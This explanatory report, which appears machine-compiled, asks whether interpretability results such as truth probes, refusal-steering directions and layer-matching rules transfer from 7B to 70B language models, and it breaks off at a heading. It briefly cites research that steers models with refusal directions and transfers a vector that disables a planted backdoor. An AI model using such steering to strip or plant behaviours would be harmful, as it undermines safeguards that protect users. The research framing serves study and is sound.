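# Do interpretability findings from 7-billion-parameter language models hold at 70 billion, and which layers should be compared?

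## What changes between a 7B and a 70B model, and what it means for a finding to carry over

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, researchers look for the internal numbers that encode a topic, whether a statement is true, or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Sometimes they change those numbers to see how the model's output changes. This work requires access to a model's parameters, the values set during training, so most of it uses models that anyone can download. Researchers usually choose one with about 7 billion parameters (7B), though the largest model in the same family often has about 70 billion. They tend to hope that their 7B findings also hold at 70B. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the two models differ and what it means for a finding to hold.

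### Layers, probes, directions and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that share one design. Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, describe the two parts of a layer: attention, which computes a weighted sum of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector on its own. A residual connection adds the output of each part to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector of a token after layer ℓ is therefore a running total:

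h(ℓ) = e + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)]

Here e is the token's starting vector, and a(i) and m(i) are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network in layer i. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its values on a given text are among the model's activations. In the text "The capital of France is", the stream at the last token initially encodes little more than the word "is". Attention adds information from "France" as the stream passes through the layers, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token, with "Paris" among the most likely.

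A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, with pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true) and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps" (false). They measured probe error as 1 minus AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so a useless probe has an error of 0.5 and a perfect one has 0.

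A direction is a vector in the same space that stands for a concept. Researchers usually compute one by averaging the activations over each of two classes of prompts and subtracting one mean from the other. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, computed a refusal direction this way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they added it to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused 99% of harmless requests. Adding a direction during a run to change the output is called steering.

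Probes and directions are both vectors as wide as the residual stream, and people reuse one as the other. This is risky because a probe can put less weight on dimensions that vary a lot within each class, while a difference of means ignores that variation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in three models of 8B to 12B parameters, the direction that best detects truthfulness or sentiment is not the one that best steers it.

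The last tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance; they look at what each feature responds to after training. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, an independent author's comparison of two models, uses one feature that responds to non-English text and another that responds to Python code. In evaluations cited by *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), such features do not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting a concept that the researcher can already name.

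### Layer counts and widths

Whether any of these tools can be tried in another model depends on how many layers that model has and how wide its residual stream is.

| Model | Layers | Residual width |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | – |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | – |

The Llama figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Qwen layer counts come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and the widths from Wu and Wei. The Gemma layer counts come from Armstrong and colleagues, who do not list widths. Papers also count layers differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33 layers for Llama-3.1-8B, apparently including the token embeddings as a layer, and other papers number layers from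 0. "Layer 16" in two papers can therefore mean neighbouring layers of the same model.

Layer count does not rise steadily with model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, while the 3B model between them has 36. The width grows from 1,536 at 1.5B to 3,584 at 7B. From 14B to 32B, the width stays at 5,120 while the layers increase from 48 to 64, and the 72B model has 80. In Gemma-2, tripling the parameters adds only four layers. So a finding such as "the signal peaks at layer 19" does not identify an obvious layer to check in a larger model. The common fix is to assume that the same fraction of the total depth is comparable, but this assumption needs testing.

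### Four meanings of "it carries over"

When a paper reports that a result at 7B "scales" or "generalises" to 70B, it may be making any of four claims.

- **The method works again.** A researcher runs the larger model, collects its activations, and trains a new probe or computes a new direction from labelled examples. Such a tool is native: its labels and activations belong to the model that uses it. The small model contributes only the recipe.
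- **The small models predict its accuracy.** Results at several small sizes follow a trend, and the trend gives the accuracy at 70B before anyone trains a probe there.
- **It works at the corresponding layer.** The researcher picks the layer at 7B, converts it into a layer at 70B by some rule, and finds the effect there without searching all 80.
- **The small model's own probe or direction works.** The researcher fits a map, usually a linear function that turns one model's activations into the other's for the same prompts, and brings the tool over through it. Such a tool is carried. Its score is its recovery, the share of the native tool's effect that it reproduces.

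Each kind of carry-over saves different work. Rerunning a method avoids inventing a new one, but it still requires labels and a search over layers. If accuracy can be predicted, a team can decide whether collecting the labels is worthwhile. A reliable rule for choosing layers removes the need for the search. A tool carried over from the smaller model removes the need for labels in the larger one, but requires running both models on a set of unlabelled prompts.

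The different senses of "carrying over" can also give different answers in practice, as with Wu and Wei's truth probe. They trained the same kind of linear probe, which reads the last token at a single layer, on all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. Rerunning the method works, since the 72B model gives a good truth probe, better than the 7B model's. Prediction also works fairly well. Across their tasks, model families and probe types, a curve fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

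Rerunning and prediction succeed for this probe, but matching relative depth fails to locate the layer where the truth signal is strongest. With 100,000 labels, the best layer is 19 of 28 at 7B and 64 of 80 at 72B. Layer 19 is 68% of the way up the 7B model, which corresponds to layer 54 in the 72B model, ten layers below the best one. Using layer 19 in the 72B model would be far worse, since it is only 24% of the way up. Missing the best layer by ten may reduce accuracy only slightly, because the 72B model's probe error is fairly flat near the top, and its error at the last layer is only 0.018 higher than at the best.

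These results also don't settle whether the 7B model's own probe would work at 72B. That probe can't be applied directly, because it has 3,584 weights and the larger model's residual stream has 8,192 numbers. A probe wouldn't transfer directly even between models of equal width. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both have a width of 8,192, so a probe from one would produce a score in the other, but the score would be meaningless because the 200th number in one model has no relation to the 200th number in the other. Sadeghi and Becker say the two states lie in spaces with different dimensions and bases. Connecting them requires a map, which Wu and Wei did not fit.

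### Why so much work stays near 7B

The main reason is memory. At 16 bits, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights alone need:

- 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB
- 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

The 7B model fits on a single 16 GB card, which *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives as the reason the 7B size is so widely used. The 70B model needs at least two 80 GB data-centre cards just to load.

Activations also take more space to store in the larger model. Saving the residual stream at every layer for one token takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, about 0.26 MB, for Llama-3.1-8B and 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, about 1.3 MB, for the 70B model. For 100,000 texts with one token each, the totals are 26 GB and 131 GB. A researcher who wants to search every layer needs this space in addition to that for the weights.

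The usual way around the problem is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits the weights of a 70B model take 70 GB, and at 4 bits 35 GB. But if only the large model is quantised, precision changes along with size. Armstrong and colleagues ran their two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, at 4 bits. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 8-bit runs for LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B, and native precision for the smaller models. If a tool behaves differently in the large model of such a study, either size or quantisation could be the cause. Running the small model at the same low precision would separate the two effects and would take very little compute.

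### The case for expecting transfer

The most explicit argument that small models can stand in for large ones is a policy proposal, *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model also release a small "analog", trained on the same data and distilled from the large model (trained to imitate its outputs), at between 0.5% and 5% of its size. It estimates that an 8B analog would cost about $93,000. A 7B model is 10% of the size of a 70B one, so the size gap that concerns most interpretability work is smaller than the one in the proposal. But distillation makes an analog more closely related to its large model than two sizes in an open model family necessarily are.

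The proposal only makes sense if methods developed on the analog work on the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues give three reasons to think so. First, they cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks of different sizes and designs converge on a shared representation because they learn from the same regularities in data. Second, they argue that capabilities grow continuously with size, so the effect of an intervention should also change predictably. The third reason concerns superposition, in which small networks store more features than they have neurons by having several share an axis. Larger networks gradually give each feature its own direction, and Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments on toy models to argue that the underlying feature directions stay stable as this happens.

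Upadhyay and colleagues say that the transfers they cite have been measured only up to 8B. Oozeer and colleagues (Oozeer also co-wrote the proposal) took a steering vector that disables a planted backdoor and transferred it from a 0.5B Qwen model to a 1.5B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model. Lee and colleagues transferred seven steering directions from 1B or 3B Llama models to the 8B model. They also found similar geometry in the token embeddings of models from 1B to 70B, but those embeddings are the tables that handle words at the model's input and output, so the result is little evidence about layer 40.

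The proposal only predicts that findings will carry over to 70B, saying "we expect" that an intervention found at 1B will steer the same concepts at 70B, or even at 700B. Its abstract overstates this by presenting generalisation to frontier scale as already demonstrated.

The reasons to expect findings to carry over are also weaker than they look. If representations become more alike as models grow, the small model has converged least, and we can't infer from the hypothesis how far a 7B model has converged. Smooth scaling concerns how well a model performs, and it doesn't guarantee that a finding stays at the same relative depth. For example, the error of the truth probe above follows a smooth curve while its best layer moves from 68% to 80% of the depth.

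Since then, at least one result has supported the prediction. Armstrong and colleagues carried a refusal direction from Llama-3.2-1B into Llama-3.1-70B and recovered 101% of the native effect, but they needed a map fitted partly on harmful and harmless prompts. With maps fitted only on ordinary questions, refusal directions recovered an average of 54% of the native effect across their model pairs.

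### The worry that larger models organise information differently

Upadhyay and colleagues also raise the opposing worry that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale, in which case they can't be studied in a small model. A subtler problem follows from their point about superposition. If a small model represents two features along one axis and a large model separates them, a direction found in the small model may be a mixture that the large model doesn't use, and in the large model it would fall between the two concepts.

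There is little direct evidence for such reorganisation. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and Gemma-2-9B on the same 688 short texts. In both models, the most specialised features respond more to surface form than to meaning, and the kinds of text that activate many features in one model tend to do so in the other (a rank correlation of 0.87). But a text activates about 1% of the features in GPT-2 and between 7% and 38% in Gemma. Texts on the same topic also cluster at every sampled layer of GPT-2, but only at the final layer of Gemma. These differences are consistent with reorganisation but don't show that size causes it, because the two models differ in almost everything, including training data, design and the autoencoders. The comparison also covers only four layers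 in each model, and the larger model is still far smaller than 70B.

The refusal directions of Armstrong and colleagues provide a better-controlled hint. In nine of their models, the native direction works halfway through the layers, but in Qwen2.5-72B it works only three quarters of the way through. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the nine include Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly the same size, also has 80 layers, and ran at the same 4-bit precision.

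## Matching layers by relative depth

The simplest way to choose a layer in a larger model is to pick the one at the same relative depth. If a direction works halfway up an 8B model, the layer to try in the 70B model is also halfway up. This requires only the two layer counts, but it assumes that processing is spread across the layers in the same proportions in both models. A few studies have searched several layers in models of different sizes, and their results give some evidence of how well this assumption holds.

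### The rule and its conventions

Suppose the small model has L layers and the large one has L′. Layer l of the small model then corresponds to the layer of the large model nearest to

l′ = (l / L) × L′

Layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to layer 40 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. Layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B corresponds to layer 54 of 80 in Qwen2.5-72B, rounded from 19/28 × 80 = 54.3.

One layer of a 32-layer model spans 80/32 = 2.5 layers of an 80-layer model, so layers 15, 16 and 17 correspond to 37.5, 40 and 42.5. Mapping from the large model to the small one, layers 39, 40 and 41 all round to layer 16. Even if the rule held exactly, it would only narrow the choice to two or three neighbouring layers. An error of two layers in finding the small model's best layer would also become an error of five in the large model.

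The formula works if l is the number of layers that a token's vector has passed through. Other conventions shift the answer slightly.

- If the numbering starts at 0, "layer 16" is the seventeenth layer. The correct conversion is 17/32 × 80 = 42.5, which becomes 41.5 when counting from 0 again. Putting 16 straight into the formula gives 40, which is 1.5 layers too low.
- Some papers include the token embedding. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write h(0) for the embedding, so h(16) is the residual stream after sixteen layers. That index works as it stands, provided L is still 32. Someone who counts the stored vectors would use 33 and 81 instead, and 16/33 × 81 gives 39.3.
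- A paper may read the stream before or after a layer. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, reads it as it enters each layer, so the reading at layer 16 is the output of layer 15. A shift of one layer is 3.6% of the depth in a 28-layer model but only 1.25% in an 80-layer one.
- Not everyone rounds to the nearest layer. Armstrong and colleagues round down. Three quarters of the way through the 46 layers of Gemma-2-27B is 34.5, and they use layer 34.

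Together these choices can move the answer by two or three layers out of 80. They may fully explain a disagreement of that size between two papers, but not one of ten layers.

### Where probes read best

Wu and Wei ran the most complete check for probes, training their truth probe on every layer of all seven Qwen2.5 models, with 100,000 labels each. In the table below, the fourth column gives the 72B layer predicted from each model's best layer. The last column gives how much lower the probe error is at the model's best layer than at its last layer.

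| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Predicted layer at 72B | Gain over last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16 of 24 | 0.67 | 53 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | 51 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 of 36 | 0.75 | 60 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 0.68 | 54 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31 of 48 | 0.65 | 52 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 of 64 | 0.70 | 56 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64 of 80 | 0.80 | – | 0.018 |

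Matching by relative depth from any of the other small models also gives too low a layer at 72B, so the ten-layer miss isn't peculiar to the 7B model. Searching more small models doesn't help much, because the average relative depth of the six is 0.68, which again gives layer 54 or 55.

The rule does well for the other sizes, though. Matching layer 19 of the 7B model by relative depth gives layers 16, 19, 24, 33 and 43 for the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 14B and 32B models. The best layers are 16, 18, 27, 31 and 45, so no prediction is off by more than three layers. The 72B model looks like an exception rather than the end of a trend, because the best layer's relative depth doesn't rise steadily with size. It is greater in the 3B model than in the 7B, 14B and 32B models, which makes it hard to fix the rule by correcting for size.

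Matching by relative depth is the better rule overall, but it does badly at 72B, the size that matters here, and counting layers down from the top does better there. The 7B model's best layer is nine below its last. Counting down nine layers in the 72B model gives layer 71, which misses its best layer by seven. The same rule gives layer 39 for the 14B model and layer 55 for the 32B model, which miss by eight and ten layers respectively.

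Choosing a layer ten too high in the 72B model should raise the error by at most about 0.018. Error rises past the best layer at every model size, and at 72B the last layer's error is only 0.018 above the best layer's, compared with 0.049 at 7B. The 72B difference covers only layers 65 to 80, so it doesn't show how much the error would rise if the chosen layer were too low.

Layer 54 comes before the best layer, so the error there depends on how quickly the curve falls from the first layer, where it is between 0.40 and 0.48 across the seven models. Using layer 54 instead of the best layer would add little error if the curve has nearly levelled off by then, but could add more than 0.018 if it is still falling. Comparing the best layer with the last doesn't show which is the case, and the predictions from all six smaller models fall on this side of the best layer.

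A gap of 0.018 is also sizable relative to the probe's total error. With a million labels, probe error at 72B is about 0.06, so the probe ranks about 6% of true–false pairs in the wrong order. Adding 0.018 would increase those mistakes by roughly 30%. The absolute gain from choosing a good layer shrinks with model size partly because there is less error to remove.

In their main experiments, Wu and Wei use relative depth more cautiously, only to pick candidate layers. They read most models at depths 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 and use the data to choose among the five. In the 72B model these are layers 32, 48, 56, 64 and 80, which include the best layer. At 7B, a depth of 0.7 falls next to layer 19. Saving five layers instead of all 80 cuts the storage for activations to a sixteenth.

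All of this evidence comes from one task in one model family. The result may also depend on which token the probe reads. Wu and Wei read the last token of the chat template, which comes after the statement, so attention has to move the relevant information there before the probe can find it. A probe on the statement's final token might work best at a different depth.

### Where a refusal direction acts

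The layer where a probe best detects a concept may not be the layer where adding a direction changes the output, because steering only works if later layers still respond to the change. The rule therefore needs a separate test for directions, and Armstrong and colleagues ran a small one. They took each model's own refusal direction at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth and added it at five strengths, from 0.1 to 1.2 times the typical length of the model's residual vectors. For each depth, they recorded the highest share of harmless requests that the model refused at any strength. These are the results for three of the five families.

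| Model | Depth 0.25 | Depth 0.5 | Depth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction makes the model refuse everything at layers 14 and 21. The rule converts these to layers 40 and 60 of the 72B model. The direction has the same effect at layer 60, but at layer 40 it has no effect at any strength. A researcher who had chosen layer 14 and checked only layer 40 might conclude that the 72B model has no such refusal direction. They could not have predicted the problem from the 7B results, because layers 14 and 21 score the same.

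The rule works better for the Llama pair. Both models do best at half depth, which is layer 16 in the 8B model and layer 40 in the 70B model. But the 8B model does equally well at layer 8, while the corresponding layer 20 of the 70B model reaches only 38%. In both families, the small model has two equally good depths, and only the deeper one carries over well to the large model.

The depth at which the direction works changes with model size differently in each family, so no single correction for size would fit all three. In the smallest Qwen model the direction works at half depth, but in the largest it works only at three-quarters depth. In Gemma the change is toward earlier layers, with the quarter-depth result rising from 5% to 56% to 100% as the models get larger. In Llama the quarter-depth result rises and then falls.

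The grid is too coarse to show how large these shifts are. A quarter of the depth is 7 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 20 layers in the 72B model. If the direction keeps working from the layer where it starts until three quarters of the depth, that first layer is between 8 and 14 in the 7B model and between 41 and 60 in the 72B model. The starting point could therefore have moved only from 0.50 to 0.51 of the depth (layers 14 and 41), a tiny failure of the relative-depth rule, or as far as from 0.29 to 0.75 (layers 8 and 60), a very large one.

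Quantisation is a smaller concern. The 4-bit weights of the two 80-layer models might explain part of a modest difference, such as the drop from 100% in Llama-3.1-8B to 88% in the 70B model. They are less likely to explain the complete failure at layer 40 of Qwen2.5-72B, because the same quantised model responds fully at layer 60.

If the test fails at layer 40, the direction found there may capture refusal poorly, or it may capture refusal well but have no effect on later layers. Adding the layer-60 direction at layer 40 would help distinguish these causes, though the two layers may not encode refusal in the same direction.

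### Why the same fraction might do the same work

An 80-layer model could use its extra layers in at least two ways. It might do the same work as a 32-layer model in its first 32 layers and use the other 48 for something new, in which case layer 16 of the smaller model would correspond to layer 16 of the larger one. Or it might spread the same work over all 80 layers in smaller steps, as the proportional rule assumes, in which case layer 16 of the smaller model would correspond to layer 40 of the larger one.

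Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, give some reason to believe it. They deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, without any retraining. The models still made the same top prediction 72% to 95% of the time. Damage to the first layer was catastrophic, but the middle layers were remarkably tolerant. From this pattern and several other measurements, they proposed four stages of inference:

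1. In *detokenization*, early layers join pieces of words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens.
2. In *feature engineering*, the model builds up features of meaning. Probes that test whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences do best in the middle layers, although the model's guess at the next token is still spread over many words.
3. In *prediction ensembling*, which starts around the midpoint, the model turns those features into candidate next tokens. Neurons that promote particular tokens become common and peak at about 85% of the depth.
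4. In *residual sharpening*, near the end, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the model settles on its output.

The proportional rule follows, at least roughly, if each stage takes the same share of the depth in every model. In all 16 models that Lad and colleagues examined, the neurons that promote particular tokens begin to appear around the midpoint, which ranges from layer 6 in the 12-layer models to layer 24 in the 48-layer ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that deeper models simply add new work at the end. However, the largest of these models has 6.9B parameters, so the results don't show whether the pattern holds at 70B.

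Csordás and colleagues took similar measurements on Llama-3.1-70B, mostly using ten maths word problems. The size of what each layer adds, relative to the residual stream, is fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. Around the same point, layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the stream to strengthening it. When the researchers skipped a layer in the second half of the model while it processed the earlier part of a text, the computation on later tokens barely changed. This suggests that these layers mainly refine the prediction for the current token.

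The 8B model seems to have a boundary at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues replaced the residual stream of individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. On an arithmetic prompt, this affected the answer until about the middle of the model, but had little effect after that. The change therefore comes near layer 16 of 32 in the 8B model and near layer 40 of 80 in the 70B model, as expected if layers correspond by relative depth. They also found that layers at the same relative depth map best onto each other in a shallow and a deep Qwen model, and concluded that deeper models mostly spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

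This supports the rule for broad stages, but choosing a layer requires more precision. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may take different paths. If prediction ensembling ran from the midpoint to about 85% of the depth, it alone would cover more than 25 layers of an 80-layer model, including layers 54 and 64. The failed prediction for the truth probe is therefore compatible with perfectly proportional stages. Layer 40 of Qwen2.5-72B, where the refusal direction fails, would be at a boundary, where a small shift could matter a lot.

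Relative depth may also suit some measurements better than others. *Evolution of LLM Stages*, an informal project by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, traced how models of several sizes recall facts. The group intervened on the models and found facts stored at almost the same relative depth at every size. Blocking attention from the subject of a question to the final token reduced accuracy at 40% to 70% of the depth in every model. Probes, however, could detect the answer in the first layers of the larger models, but only after the halfway point in the smaller ones.

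Further interventions suggested that the models weren't using the information in those early layers. The answer began to affect the output only 7 to 9 layers after a probe could read it. Relative depth may therefore be better at predicting where a model uses information than where a probe can first detect it. The refusal direction in Qwen is a reason not to rely on this, since steering measures an effect on the output and matching by relative depth still failed at layer 40.

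### Two peaks where a smaller model has one

The rule also depends on each model having one best layer to match. Bogdan's experiments suggest that this isn't always true. Bogdan trained simple predictors on each layer's activations for very short texts, such as "An apple" or "A church and organ". The tasks were to predict whether an object has a property such as being edible, how strongly two items are related, and whether a four-part analogy is valid (for example, "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid).

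In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, predictors work best at layers 2 to 7 for properties of single objects, layers 8 to 12 for relations between two items, and layers 10 to 15 for analogies. Performance has one main peak for each type, and the peak comes later for more complex relationships. At the same relative depths in an 80-layer model, the range would be about layers 23 to 34 for relations and 29 to 43 for analogies.

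In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, accuracy instead peaks twice in all four experiments on relations and analogies, first at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33. The pattern is clearest in what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add to the residual stream. It also appears in Qwen-2.5-72B, another 80-layer model. Size alone doesn't produce the pattern, because it is absent from DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236B parameters but uses a mixture-of-experts design that activates only some of them for each token.

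The later peak is about where the rule places relations between two items, but the earlier peak doesn't fit the rule. Its layers, 12 to 16 of 80, correspond to about layers 4 to 6 of 28, where the small model represents single objects best. Someone who carried over the small model's labels by relative depth would describe these layers as processing individual words, and would miss that predictors can already detect relations and whole analogies there. By layer number, the early peak is much closer to the small model's range for analogies, 10 to 15. Two models are too few to establish whether the large model does its early work in about as many layers as the small one and then does something extra.

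The comparison also has limitations. The large Llama is instruction-tuned, because Meta released no other version of Llama-3.3, so training may differ as well as size. The datasets are small, with sixty word pairs in one experiment and fifty analogies in another. Most importantly for work at 7B, the comparison includes no model between 3B and 70B, so a 7B model might have one peak or two.

A further experiment may help explain the second peak. Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the short text and read the activations at the last word of the filler, so a predictor had to recover information from the start of the passage. In the 3B model, this information was strongest in deeper layers than without the filler. In the 70B model, it began to rise in the dip between the two peaks, and in the residual stream it was strongest around layer 35, close to the second peak. One possible explanation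 is that the large model first works out the meaning of nearby words and then combines it with the wider context. Bogdan also suggests that large models may run several such progressions in parallel.

The length of the text can change which layer works best, even within a single model. A comparison of two model sizes should therefore use the same texts and read activations at the same token in both, or the effect of different prompts will look like a difference between the models.

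Two peaks also make a sparse search risky. A grid at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, like the one for the refusal direction, would test layers 20, 40 and 60. Layer 20 is in the dip, and the other two are past the second peak. The proportional rule does better because it matches layer 10 of the 28-layer model to layer 29 of 80, which is inside the second peak. Layer 29 may be good enough for a probe. The choice between the peaks could matter more for steering, because a change at layer 14 can affect everything computed at the second peak, but a change at layer 29 is too late to affect the first.

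## Matching layers by measurement

Matching layers by relative depth uses only the two models' layer counts. A researcher who can run both models can also measure which layers are similar by giving both models the same texts and comparing their activations. This requires no labels and may reveal pairings that relative depth would miss.

### Building an affinity matrix

The comparison produces an affinity matrix, a table with one row for each layer of the first model and one column for each layer of the second. For Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80, that makes 32 × 80 = 2,560 cells. To fill it in, a researcher:

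1. runs both models on the same set of texts;
2. saves one vector per text and layer, often the residual stream at the last token;
3. computes a similarity score for every pair of layers, using all the texts at once.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, built these matrices for every pair among 24 open models with 1B to 70B parameters. They used 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, mostly news articles. For that many texts, the saved vectors take about 0.5 GB for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 GB for the 70B model, so storage isn't an obstacle.

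The third step needs a score that doesn't compare the two models' vectors directly, because they have different widths and unrelated coordinates. The usual solution is to compare texts with each other inside each model, then check whether the same texts are alike in both. Two scores of this kind are common.

Mutual k-nearest neighbours, the one Wolfram and Schein used, compares lists. For each text x, let N(x) be the k texts whose activations are closest to those of x at layer i of the first model, and N′(x) the k closest at layer j of the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

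M(i, j) = (1/n) × Σ |N(x) ∩ N′(x)| / k

The sum runs over all n texts. Identical lists give 1, and unrelated layers give about k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 2,048 texts, that chance level is about 0.005.

The other common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses all pairs of texts instead of only the closest. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) sets out the calculation. Write the n activations of one layer as the rows of a matrix X, and those of the other layer as the rows of Y. The products XXᵀ and YYᵀ are then n × n tables that hold the inner product of every pair of texts. After centring both tables, which makes every row and column average zero, call them K and L. Then

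CKA = Σ K(a,b) L(a,b) / ( √Σ K(a,b)² × √Σ L(a,b)² )

where each sum runs over all pairs of texts a and b. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating one model's space or rescaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out, and a high score doesn't identify which features the two models share.

The two scores can disagree completely. For example, one layer of each model might represent each of six texts, three about sport (a, b, c) and three about cooking (d, e, f), with a single number.

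| Layer | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | −11 | −10 | −8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Large model | −11 | −8 | −10 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Both layers separate the two topics. With one number per text, linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the rows, which is (562/570)² = 0.97. But the nearest neighbour of text a is b in the small model and c in the large one, and the nearest neighbours of the other five texts also differ between the models. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is therefore 0.

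Real models show a milder version of this gap. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models by correlating their tables of distances between texts. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but only about 0.10 among each text's nearest 0.5%. Wolfram and Schein use ten neighbours out of 2,048, which is also about 0.5%, so they work at a level of detail where agreement is harder to find. Working at this level should help with pairing layers, because a score that mostly reflects a text's topic can be high for many pairs of layers, and the best pair won't stand out.

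### Mistral-7B against Llama-3.1-70B

Wolfram and Schein begin with one text, a web page about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of the page's ten nearest neighbours. Many of these neighbours end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the match may rest on something superficial. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model share six of ten. The Llama model's neighbours at layer 30 include none of its neighbours at layer 10. The neighbours therefore change with depth in a similar way in two models from different companies.

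The full matrices have the same pattern. In each, the high scores run along a diagonal from the first layers of both models to the last, and the best match for a layer generally lies near the same relative depth. There is some slack even here. Layer 10 of 32 is at a relative depth of 0.31 and layer 20 of 42 is at 0.48, while the proportional partner of layer 10 would be layer 13. (Wolfram and Schein don't claim that layer 20 is the best match for layer 10, only that the two are similar.)

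Wolfram and Schein's comparison of Mistral-7B with Llama-3.1-70B is the closest to this report's question, and it fits the proportional rule less well. The early layers match almost one to one. The middle layers of the 70B model correspond to only a few layers of the 7B model, and the late layers all look so alike that the diagonal fades. Wolfram and Schein call this pattern typical and say that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one. They suggest that models of any size need about the same number of layers to parse their input, while the more abstract work in the middle is optional, so a small model can do less of it.

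For an early layer, the two rules give very different answers.

| Layer of a 32-layer model | Partner among 80 layers, by proportion | Partner if early layers match one to one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 | 30 | 12 |
| 16 | 40 | 16 |

The right-hand column is approximate because Wolfram and Schein describe the pattern from a heat map and don't list the pairs. If the first 16 layers match one to one, the small model's other 16 must correspond to the large model's remaining 64, an average of four each.

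Earlier evidence supports both columns. Bogdan's early peak in the 70B Llama model fits one-to-one matching, while the refusal direction of Armstrong and colleagues fits proportion better in the Llama pair, though nobody tried it at layer 16 of the 70B model. Both results can be right, because a list of nearest neighbours reflects what dominates the activations at the end of a news article, and a refusal direction is only one direction among thousands. The truth probe can't be checked against a matrix, because the 24 models include no Qwen model.

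The matrix also depends on the texts. The diagonal looks much the same with film reviews as with news, but it disappears with random strings of letters and digits. On those strings, the early and late layers of different models all match each other, because they group strings by their last few characters, and the middle layers don't match anything. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B match at every depth on web text, but their late layers differ on prompts that test instruction-following. Chat prompts are therefore the right texts for a matrix used to pair layers for a refusal probe. The value of k matters much less, since the diagonal is visible even at k = 1.

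### What the significance test can tell apart

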